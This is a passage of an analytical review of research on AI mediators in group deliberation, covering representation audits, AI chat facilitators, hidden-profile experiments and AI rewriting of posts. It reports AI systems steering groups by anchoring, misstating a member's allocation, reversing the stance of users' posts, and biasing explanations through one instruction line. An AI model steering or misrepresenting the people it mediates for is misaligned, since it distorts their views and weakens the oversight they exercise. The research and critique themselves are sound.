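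The system had a higher average rating than four simpler methods on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the comments. On reviews of an obesity drug, a slate that the model wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15 out of 6. That was better than the 2.75 for a single prompt that included all the reviews, and not far below the full system's 3.39. Perhaps GPT-4o tends to rate generic statements highly. Even by its ratings, between 5% and 19% of the sampled alternative statements exposed a violation in the full system's slates, so a panel that adopts a method with a proven guarantee still has to check each slate.

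### Auditing a list or summary that already exists

An auditor can use the same definitions to test a finished slate, whoever wrote it. With approval votes, the auditor counts, for each statement not on the slate, how many of its supporters approve nothing on the slate. If any count reaches $n/k$, the slate fails justified representation. The auditor needs the votes but not access to the model.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, ran a version of this audit on 12 sessions of deliberative polls, events where a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then questions experts. Eight sessions were about US democratic reform and four about AI chatbots and agents. Participants proposed 48 to 293 questions per session, and moderators had time for 7 to 11. For each list of questions, De and colleagues computed the size of the largest group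 with an unmet claim, divided by $n/k$. Lower values are better, and a list fails at 1 or above.

| How the questions were chosen | Range of values over 12 sessions | Sessions with a value above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By moderators, at the event | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| At random (average of 100 draws) | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 attempts) | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100 attempts) | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |
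| Best selection of participants' own questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

The moderators' lists failed in half of the sessions, and in three they did worse than an average random draw. A single list written by a model would usually have done better, but not always. The best selection of participants' own questions beat the best of 100 AI lists in six sessions, including the four with the most questions, and lost in three. A panel may therefore not need AI to write anything. It could select from its members' own words, so that nobody has to trust a paraphrase, but finding the best selection can take too long during a live event.

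The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators. The two best methods directly optimized the score in the table, while the moderators may have wanted questions that the experts could answer well. De and colleagues also had no votes, so they estimated how much a participant would value a question from its similarity, measured with text embeddings, to the question that participant had proposed. Two questions about ranked voting can have similar embeddings even if one is about its cost and the other about its fairness.

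Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy is a harder case because the text to audit was an official summary. The government used language models to sort the responses, and staff reviewed the results. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared 5,253 responses on two topics, education and trust, with the six-sentence official summary of each topic. Mahajan scored each response by its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. On education, the average score was 0.514, while six randomly drawn responses used in place of the summary would have averaged 0.565. On trust, the figures were 0.533 and 0.579.

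Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. Those figures mean little, because a response counts as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls that low. It matters more that the summaries of this consultation about AI covered critics of AI worst. The summaries excluded 79% of the respondents who criticised the use of educational technology and 88% of those who distrusted technology and its oversight, but none of those who wrote about workforce skills.

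That does not necessarily break the rule of justified representation. With 2,496 responses on education and six sentences, a group needs 416 members to be entitled to a sentence. The 173 critics of educational technology were too few on their own. Together with two other groups, one sceptical of AI in education and one opposed to AI in society, they numbered 864, enough for two sentences if they would all accept the same ones. Similarity scores don't measure whether they would. The scores may also be biased towards the random draw, because members of the public write more like each other than like a government department. An auditor could settle both points by asking a few hundred respondents to rate the official sentences and some alternatives.

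Stricter audits are harder to run. He, Vollen and Elkind (2026), in *Check, Please*, study tests that give larger groups a claim to several places. They prove that one such test is computationally intractable in general and offer a looser version that a computer can run quickly. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, replace the pass-or-fail verdict with an account for each voter. Every selected item costs one unit, and a program calculates each voter's budget, meaning how much they could have contributed to the items they approve. Large differences between budgets suggest that some voters had more influence than others. An overseer who suspects that their views were left out of a slate would probably find these budgets more useful than a certificate that the slate passed.

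### Does a group have one will to find?

Each method in use would give the 100 hospital overseers a different result. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose its single statement, would pick a statement supporting release, because 60 of the overseers prefer such a statement to any other. Bridging would favour a statement that all the camps accept, perhaps that hospitals must report errors. A balanced slate would contain three statements supporting release, one supporting restriction and one compromise.

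Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that every such method has its own account of representation built in, usually without making it explicit. Opinion polls rest on the assumption that a small random sample can stand for everyone. Polis and Community Notes count a statement as representative if people who otherwise differ endorse it. In generative social choice, representation means that groups get shares of the slate in proportion to their size. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a group has no will independent of the procedure for finding it, only "reasonable representations" that it should use as a guide without being bound by them.

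Experiments with different rules fit this view. Hafid and colleagues compared several rules on real opinions about the right to protest, and none was best by every standard. When the slate had only two or three places, rules based on justified representation left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of on divisive questions. Bridging found the opinions with the widest support across political groups, and a rule that maximised variety covered the range of opinion best. Picking the most popular opinions represented people no better than picking at random. But the trade-offs can be mild. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), requiring justified representation when ranking comments about campus protests improved representation without worsening other measures of conversation quality.

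Revel and Pénigaud are right about divided groups, but their conclusion matters less for united ones. If 95 of 100 overseers want a delay, any sensible method will report it. The three overseers whose majority preferences formed a cycle best support Revel and Pénigaud's view, since they had no majority favourite. Most panels will fall between these two cases. They have to decide how much they owe their minorities before they can choose a method, and no model can work that out from the overseers' opinions.

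Revel and Pénigaud also warn against treating the output of these systems as a binding decision. This is tempting with a single statement because it already reads like a decision. A slate shows the disagreement, but a hospital can't both release an assistant and delay it, so the panel still has to choose. It could use the slate to learn the positions and then vote.

A balanced slate contains several versions of the most popular position by design, which can split its supporters in that vote. If each hospital overseer votes for one favourite, the 60 supporters of release split three ways and restriction wins with 25 votes. A clone-independent voting rule, such as the Schulze method, avoids this. The panel could also vote on the three possible actions and keep the slate as a record of the reasons.

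## AI facilitators in live group decisions about money

Panel members usually talk before they vote, and an AI mediator can join the conversation as a facilitator. The Habermas Machine instead drafts statements for people who write alone. A facilitator in a live chat decides within seconds whom to ask, which proposals to repeat and when to suggest that the group is ready to decide.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues tested AI facilitators with 879 people, who worked in groups of three to help divide $7,200 in real money among nine charities. The facilitators didn't bring the groups significantly closer to agreement, but participants preferred having one. One charity received less in the rounds with a facilitator, which Parisi and colleagues call algorithmic steering.

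### The task and its consensus score

Each group met in a text chat under animal names and played three rounds, with three new charities each time. In each round, members first divided a budget among the charities in private. They then chatted for up to five minutes and divided the budget again. The second allocations counted toward the donations.

In the first study, 68 groups had a different model as facilitator in each round, either Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini, once as a summarising facilitator and once as a principles-based one. The summarising facilitator recapped views and pointed out overlaps. The principles-based facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing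 too quickly, and responded mostly with questions. Neither was supposed to introduce its own ideas. The models in both studies were small, fast ones from 2025, so the results can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Participants earned the same hourly rate whatever they decided. But they knew that the more a group agreed, the more weight its split would have in the final donations, so anyone who cared about the charities had a reason to seek agreement.

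The team measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{300\alpha + 100}{4}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two members' allocations to the same charity, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two allocations in the round, whichever charities they went to. If the members agree completely on an unequal split, $D_o$ is 0 and the score is 100.

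The score can behave strangely when a group likes all three charities about equally, as in the second row of this example.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a clear favourite | 80/10/10 | 70/20/10 | 60/20/20 | 95 |
| Group that splits evenly | 34/33/33 | 33/34/33 | 33/33/34 | 0 |

The members of the second group differ by at most one percentage point, but $D_e$ is tiny too, so the group gets the lowest possible score. If all three had chosen exactly a third for each charity, the score would be undefined. This flaw probably doesn't explain why facilitators failed to raise agreement, because a simpler measure of how far members moved toward each other also showed no clear effect.

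### What changed with a facilitator

The table shows averages per round from the second study.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
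| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Parisi and colleagues describe the facilitators' effects on consensus as consistently positive but not significant. However, scores rose less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator. Scores had little room to improve, since at least half of the rounds without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

Even so, when participants looked back on all three rounds, they preferred a facilitated one significantly more often than chance would predict. Those who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to prefer the unaided round (correlation −0.32). This is relevant to oversight because members of an oversight group should care about the outcome.

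Participants in the first study preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude Haiku, but their preferences were a poor predictor of results. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per conversation, nearly six times as many as the three group members combined, while Gemini wrote 538 and Haiku wrote 226. Consensus scores rose by 28 points with Haiku and 17 with GPT-5 mini, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

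### Did people only feel included?

Many participants said they preferred a facilitator because it made sure everyone was heard. The team counted 90 such comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the principles-based one. Yet members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, a mismatch that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". The principles-based facilitator planned to invite a quiet member 251 times over 225 conversations, though it didn't send every message it planned.

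The illusion looks weaker in the ratings participants gave right after each round, when they felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The praise came later, from people explaining a choice they had just made, so some of it may be rationalisation. According to the paper, participants also trusted the facilitated process more, but its survey had no questions about trust.

Counting messages can also miss inclusion. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's only suggestion and the group adopts it, that member has gained influence without sending more messages. Parisi and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure whose ideas the group adopts.

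### How repeating a proposal could steer a group

The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget for three charities was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator. If all groups had equal weight, the two shifts would have cost the charity about $65 of the roughly $780 it would otherwise have received from the second study.

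The proposed mechanism is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. When a facilitator restates one member's unusual split, the split becomes more prominent and may look like an official option.

In one conversation from the first study, a group had to divide money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear had given the animal charities 40% each and the orphans 20%. Alligator had given the orphans nothing but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and nine seconds later Bear said 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0 to the group and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "symbolic" share for the orphans. Nobody did, and Gemini announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after its greeting.

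Whoever proposed the split was ready to abandon it, but Gemini had made it the only proposal under consideration. All three members preferred animals, though, and Bear may have been responding directly to Alligator, so the group could have reached the same result without Gemini.

GPT-5 mini did worse in another conversation. It opened by proposing three splits of its own, including one labelled "urgent need" that gave half the money to Sudan, and a member promptly chose that one. It then kept averaging the members' latest figures into new proposals. In the last one, it counted Swan as giving 40% to the rainforest, although Swan had just written 20%. This error, a clear case of mediator bias, made the proposal 21/34/45 instead of 14/34/52. Time ran out four seconds later, so nobody could correct it.

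### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues planned their tests of consensus and preference in advance but looked for shifts at individual charities only afterwards, an analysis they call exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they made 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. The reported p-value for the women's charity is below 0.001, so it remains significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

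But that p-value is probably too low, because the test treats every observation as independent, while members of the same group usually ended up with nearly the same split. Each group discussed the women's charity in only one of its three rounds, so each condition has data from about 75 groups, or 225 people. If the observations were individual people and every group agreed completely, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06. The test does seem to have treated each person as an observation. A shift of 3.8 points across 75 groups would be this significant only if the groups' allocations had a standard deviation of about 7 points or less, but in the published transcripts, groups gave the orphans' charity anything from 0 to 40%.

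Both shifts also share a baseline, the 75 unaided groups. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the women's charity, both facilitators would appear to have shifted money away from it. The team could check this by using its existing data to compare how much members changed their allocations during the discussion.

Anchoring doesn't fully explain the result either. Repeating unusual proposals should raise some groups' allocations and lower others'. It would lower the average for the women's charity only if the unusual proposals were mostly low or the facilitators repeated the low ones more often. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities that unaided groups disagreed about more, which fits anchoring. But chance would produce the same pattern, because averages are less precise when allocations vary more.

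Even if the shift is real, the experiment can't show that it is specific to AI, because it had no human facilitator for comparison. A person who recaps proposals might anchor a group just as much. Five minutes also gives a group little time to question a number. A longer discussion might weaken the effect, or strengthen it by giving the facilitator more chances to repeat itself.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) seems to contradict the steering claim. In its experiment, an AI guided participants' reflection on policy questions. Opinions converged more tightly within these groups than within the control groups, but the overall direction of change didn't differ. However, steering can occur without changing an overall average. In the charity task, for example, the shares always add up to 100%, so the average shift across charities is zero no matter how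 strongly a facilitator steers.

It is plausible but not established that an AI facilitator can steer a group by restating some members' proposals. A replication that named the women's charity in advance would be fairly cheap. Meanwhile, a facilitator could show all the members' proposals side by side instead of repeating one or two.

### When each member knows something different

The members of the charity groups all had the same information, but members of an oversight panel often won't. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all know the same two reasons to release an AI system, and each also knows a different reason to delay that the others don't. If all the reasons count equally, each person's own information favors release by two reasons to one, but their combined information favors delay by three to two.

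In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the best option is apparent only to a group that pools what its members know. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which such groups talked far more about what everyone already knew than about what only some members knew, and found the best option much less often than groups whose members all had the full information. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which several US agencies each held clues to the plot.

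Evidence about an AI system can be scattered across a panel in the same way. All its members may have read the same encouraging test results, while one has seen a security flaw and another has heard complaints from users. The comparison is limited because a hidden-profile task has a built-in correct answer and its participants have no reason to conceal anything.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind with 1,475 participants in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the 30 facts about the cities. A favourable fact counted as +1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0.

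| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from all 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Score from any one member's facts | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Every member therefore started with a reason to prefer Myloria, although Eldoron was clearly the best choice. Some groups had no help, others got a single reminder to share information, and the rest had a facilitator, either an untrained human or GPT-4o. The facilitators were told to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons, but they knew none of the facts.

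| | Extra facts shared, compared with no help | Groups in which everyone added a new fact | Groups that would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts they shared | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 1.3 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

GPT-4o got people to share significantly more facts than any of the alternatives. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found this helpful and others felt singled out. But groups with GPT-4o didn't choose Eldoron more often, and the differences in the last two columns aren't significant.

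Much of the problem was that groups didn't use the facts they had heard. The shared facts pointed to Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, but only 23% of all the GPT-4o groups chose it. Facts about Myloria were more strongly linked to the decision than facts about the other cities, perhaps because people kept defending their first impression. Groups might reasonably give some facts more weight than others, but this is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. An oversight panel could likewise hear every warning and still approve the system its members liked at the start.

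### A newer facilitator and better decisions

Córdova and colleagues got a better result in November 2026. In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose among job candidates. GPT-5 wrote summaries, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when a group agreed too quickly. It posted when it judged that a message would help, whereas GPT-4o had posted every 90 seconds. The share of groups that chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

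Their task was easier because one of the three members started out with information that favoured the right candidate. GPT-5 also had an advantage that a mediator on a real panel might lack. It didn't know the candidates' ratings, but its instructions for group chats listed which topics each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about each topic. A real panel could give its mediator a similar list of the members' areas of knowledge.

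The measure of success may also overstate the AI's benefit. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously at all. In 11 of these groups, no member had seen enough evidence by the end to identify the best candidate, but six of the 11 chose that candidate anyway, compared with one of eight such groups without AI. The numbers are small, but better use of evidence can hardly explain them. Some of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often and happening to agree on the best candidate. Córdova and colleagues could help distinguish this from better use of evidence by reporting how often groups agreed on a wrong candidate, which is the kind of mistake an oversight panel would most want to avoid.

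### Speaking up against senior colleagues

Members may also withhold information because sharing it is risky. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Korean participants into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Seniors received instructions that favoured a safe choice, while juniors received instructions that favoured a bold one. Juniors believed the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus.

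Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior member could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Only the junior member knew about this channel.

The counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised. One said that they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But juniors felt less safe to disagree with the private channel, which was expected to protect them better. Their average safety rating fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. The seniors often dismissed what the AI posted ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and the juniors saw their own arguments ignored. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*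 (2026), which revisits the experiment, attributes this to the seniors' belief that no human was behind the messages.

Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The AI also had little influence on the outcome, since about 80% of decisions went the seniors' way. The juniors were more satisfied with the counterarguments, which is another case of people liking a process more without gaining much power over its result.

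It may have been a mistake to hide that a person was behind the AI's words. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual character that sits at the table and speaks for hesitant members without naming them. Each member could privately give it points to raise, so the others had reason to think that a colleague might be behind its words. In a trial with 16 people, eight used the character to make a point they didn't make aloud themselves, while three used an anonymous text board this way. The team saw the character's points lead to a discussion among several people three times, but never saw a post on the board do so.

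This evidence is very preliminary, and members of a four-person panel can often guess who made an anonymous objection. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to write a short reply to every counterargument before the vote, a simpler safeguard that works no matter who raised the point.

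## AI that rewrites or explains what people say to each other

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, junior members could have GPT-4o rephrase their objections before the seniors read them. An AI that rewrites a message can change its meaning as well as its tone. LinkedIn also had a tool for more than two years that improved users' posts, and X has a button that makes Grok explain other people's posts.

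*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen when one AI mediates between many people who influence each other. The researchers had nine language models edit posts, built a mathematical model of how the changes would spread, and audited X's button. The study had no human participants, so evidence about how writers and readers react has to come from other experiments.

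### Nine models told to keep the meaning

The team used tweets and sentences from websites that people had already labelled as for or against one of 13 topics, including gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. The models either turned a sentence into a post or improved a tweet, with instructions to keep the user's "voice and meaning".

The team scored the texts using text embeddings, as in one of the bias checks on the Habermas Machine. For each topic, they found the average position of the texts in favour and of the texts against. A new text gets a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it is closer to. The final score combines the scores from five embedding models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. It matched the human labels on about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the sentences. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its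 score before.

In one example, a feminist tweeted that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. A Llama model rewrote the tweet as a proud declaration of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted tweets towards "in favour" on five of six topics and against the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly shifted them the same way. In their summary for the public, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) add that the edits tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to oppose the death penalty.

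These results leave out edits that reversed a post's stance, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common for some models and mostly went in one direction.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
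| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these are probably scoring errors, but others are clear reversals. One user mocked a warning about melting ice and added the tag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model turned the tweet into a sincere warning tagged #ClimateAction. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than Gemma and the only proprietary model in the test, reversed far fewer posts, but it turned posts opposing feminism into posts supporting it 20 times as often as the other way round.

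### Opinion, tone and instructions

Asking an AI mediator for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will change other people's messages. To test whether the bias arises because models edit texts towards their own opinions, the team asked five of the models to write a statement on each of the six tweet topics and scored the statements in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias (0.41 squared). On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits tended to go against it.

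Tone may explain part of the rest. Editing tends to make a post more cheerful, and tweets against feminism or climate action are often scornful. Many atheist tweets about religion are scornful too, which would explain why atheism is the exception. In one case, a user worried that they might end up becoming a vicar. A Gemma model rewrote the tweet as a cheerful request for prayers, and the new version scored as much more opposed to atheism, which the user hadn't mentioned.

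If an AI mediator makes every message more positive, that should worry a panel of overseers more than a political lean would, because it would weaken their objections to an AI system and leave their praise unchanged.

Tone can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also changes with political instructions. The team added one of six lines to Gemma's instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to its liberal counterpart. The more liberal the line, the more the edits favoured Hillary Clinton and the less they favoured Donald Trump. The bias in favour of abortion shrank and then reversed as the line became more conservative. An operator can therefore change which side the edits favour by adding one sentence that users never see.

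### Writers seldom correct the edits

Users can reject a bad edit, but the first study did not test whether they would. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this in its main study, in which 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

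About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that an AI had helped with any of them. With AI, the writers seemed more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, more confident by 7.8 and more optimistic by 9.6, and they seemed less angry. Most of the writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their views look more extreme. Perceived confidence rose by about 18 points for writers who had seemed unsure in their own words, but by less than 3 for those who had already seemed sure. A panel needs to know whether a colleague is certain about a safety flaw or only suspects one, and this effect would make that harder to tell.

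Warning the writers about these effects changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect either. Generating several drafts and using a model trained on the readers' ratings to pick the least distorting one cut the gain in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that wants people to like its writing tool has little reason to fix the problem.

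The distortion also affected readers. In another experiment with almost 8,000 people, AI-assisted paragraphs that had greatly changed the impression of the writer moved readers' opinions 2.9 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. Paragraphs that had changed it little did not move opinions significantly further than the writers' own.

Röttger and colleagues measured whether writers seemed more extreme, whichever side they were on, so their study doesn't confirm the lean in one direction that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Studies also disagree about what AI does to a text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that polishing kept the core content but made writing styles more alike. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reports that even edits limited to grammar significantly changed the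 meaning of essays, and that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side, which is the opposite of making writers seem more extreme. The kind of distortion probably depends on the task and the prompt, so a panel can't assume that a finding about one tool applies to another.

According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, LinkedIn is replacing its post improver with a proofreader that is supposed to leave the user's voice alone. Jaques's finding about grammar suggests that someone should check whether it does.

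Two experiments suggest that rewriting can help. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI offered more polite and validating versions of people's messages. Partners rated the conversations more highly, and people's policy positions did not shift systematically. In the paper's own experiment, 711 people discussed divisive topics and could change groups between rounds. When the AI's suggestions took account of what the other members thought, people with different opinions became more likely to stay in the same group. Suggestions based only on the user's own view had no such effect. But participants could ignore the suggestions, and many used few or none, whereas panel members who read each other only through an AI would not have that choice.

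### How small edits add up

To work out what happens over many rounds, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and it changes after every round:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

- $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, so $x_i(0)$ is their starting opinion.
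- $\lambda_i$ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that starting opinion.
- $W_{ij}$ is the share of the remaining weight that they give to person $j$. The shares add up to 1.
- $f$ is what the AI does to an opinion on its way to the reader. With no AI, $f(x) = x$.

The simplest version of $f$ is a steady pull towards one point:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

Here $m$ is the share of the original opinion that the AI keeps, and $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the only opinion it leaves unchanged. Suppose 0 means "delay the system", 1 means "release it", and the overseers' average opinion starts at 0.45. If $m = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.8$, their messages read as if the average were $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. The one-off bias is the difference, 0.07.

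If everyone has the same stubbornness $\lambda$ and influence is balanced, the lasting shift in the average opinion is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off bias}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the fraction is $0.7 / 0.44$, or about 1.59, so the one-off bias of 0.07 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.11. The bias grows because the AI edits messages every round. Ana reads an edited message from Ben and moves slightly towards release. The AI then edits her next message, which already reflects her new position. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and always holds the same opinion.

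| After round | Average opinion | Average as the messages read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Many | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The average would stay at 0.45 without the AI, but with it, a group that leaned towards delay leans towards release after two rounds. Anyone who judged the group's opinion from the edited messages would think it favoured release before any member had changed their mind.

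The formula makes the strong assumptions that the AI edits everyone's messages, that its pull is linear, and that everyone has the same total influence. The last is realistic for a small panel whose members listen to each other equally. The lasting shift also depends heavily on how much weight members give their starting opinion. With $m = 0.8$, the shift is larger than the one-off bias only if that weight is below about 44%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the shift would be 0.06, less than the original 0.07.

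The linear pull is the least realistic assumption. It would make a strong supporter at 0.9 sound milder, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people sound more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore fitted curves to Gemma's edits for their simulations. They ran these on real networks of accounts, including a Twitter network of about 81,000, and assumed that the AI edited the posts of a fixed share of users.

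The largest amplification, 8.9 times the one-off bias, comes from these simulations. It is the highest value across a range of settings for abortion, with 60% of users relying on the AI. The shift grew as users became less stubborn and was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. In the linear formula, the amplification cannot exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so a factor of 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinion a weight of only about 10%, and few overseers are likely to be that easy to sway.

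Nobody has measured such a shift in a real group, so the claim in the team's public summary that AI can "manipulate opinion at scale" goes further than the evidence. The true effect could be smaller, because people may discount messages they know an AI has edited, as Lee and colleagues' seniors did. It could also be larger, because the model leaves out any effect on the writer. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports on a study in which biased writing suggestions swayed users' beliefs.

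### One line in Grok's instructions

When a user on X presses "Explain this post", Grok answers with three short points of context. Unlike a Community Note, this explanation appears without raters voting on it first. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using the instructions X has published for Grok, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran each post five times, which produced 1,170 claims, and had GPT-5.4 label each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

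Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time. They supported the pro-life posts more than half of the time and opposed them 4% of the time. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the team estimated that claims about pro-life posts were about 24 percentage points more likely to support the post than claims about pro-choice posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points. The difference in opposition was much smaller, at 4 points.

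The instructions contain four guidelines for a good answer. The team removed them one at a time and reran the test. Only one significantly changed the bias: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves.) Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. The other guidelines had more even-handed effects. For example, asking for relevant context made the claims more neutral, while asking for scientific evidence made them favor one side more often.

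The experiment removed the whole line, so it can't show whether the result came from the words about mainstream narratives, as the team wrote in its public summary, or from "based" or even "truthful". It also can't show whether anyone at X wanted this result.

GPT-5.4's labels are also in doubt, since the paper reports no comparison with labels from people. The judge also had to decide which side a fact helps, and one of the examples it received counted a medical review about when a fetus can feel pain as an argument for abortion. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found a related weakness in models, whose judgments of political stance can change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

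Some of the 0.24 could have come from a judge biased in one direction. Such bias is less likely to explain the effect of the guideline, because the same judge labelled claims about the same posts, written with and without the guideline. For judge bias to explain the effect, the guideline would have had to change the style of Grok's claims in a way that misled the judge. The evidence that the guideline matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about how biased the feature is.

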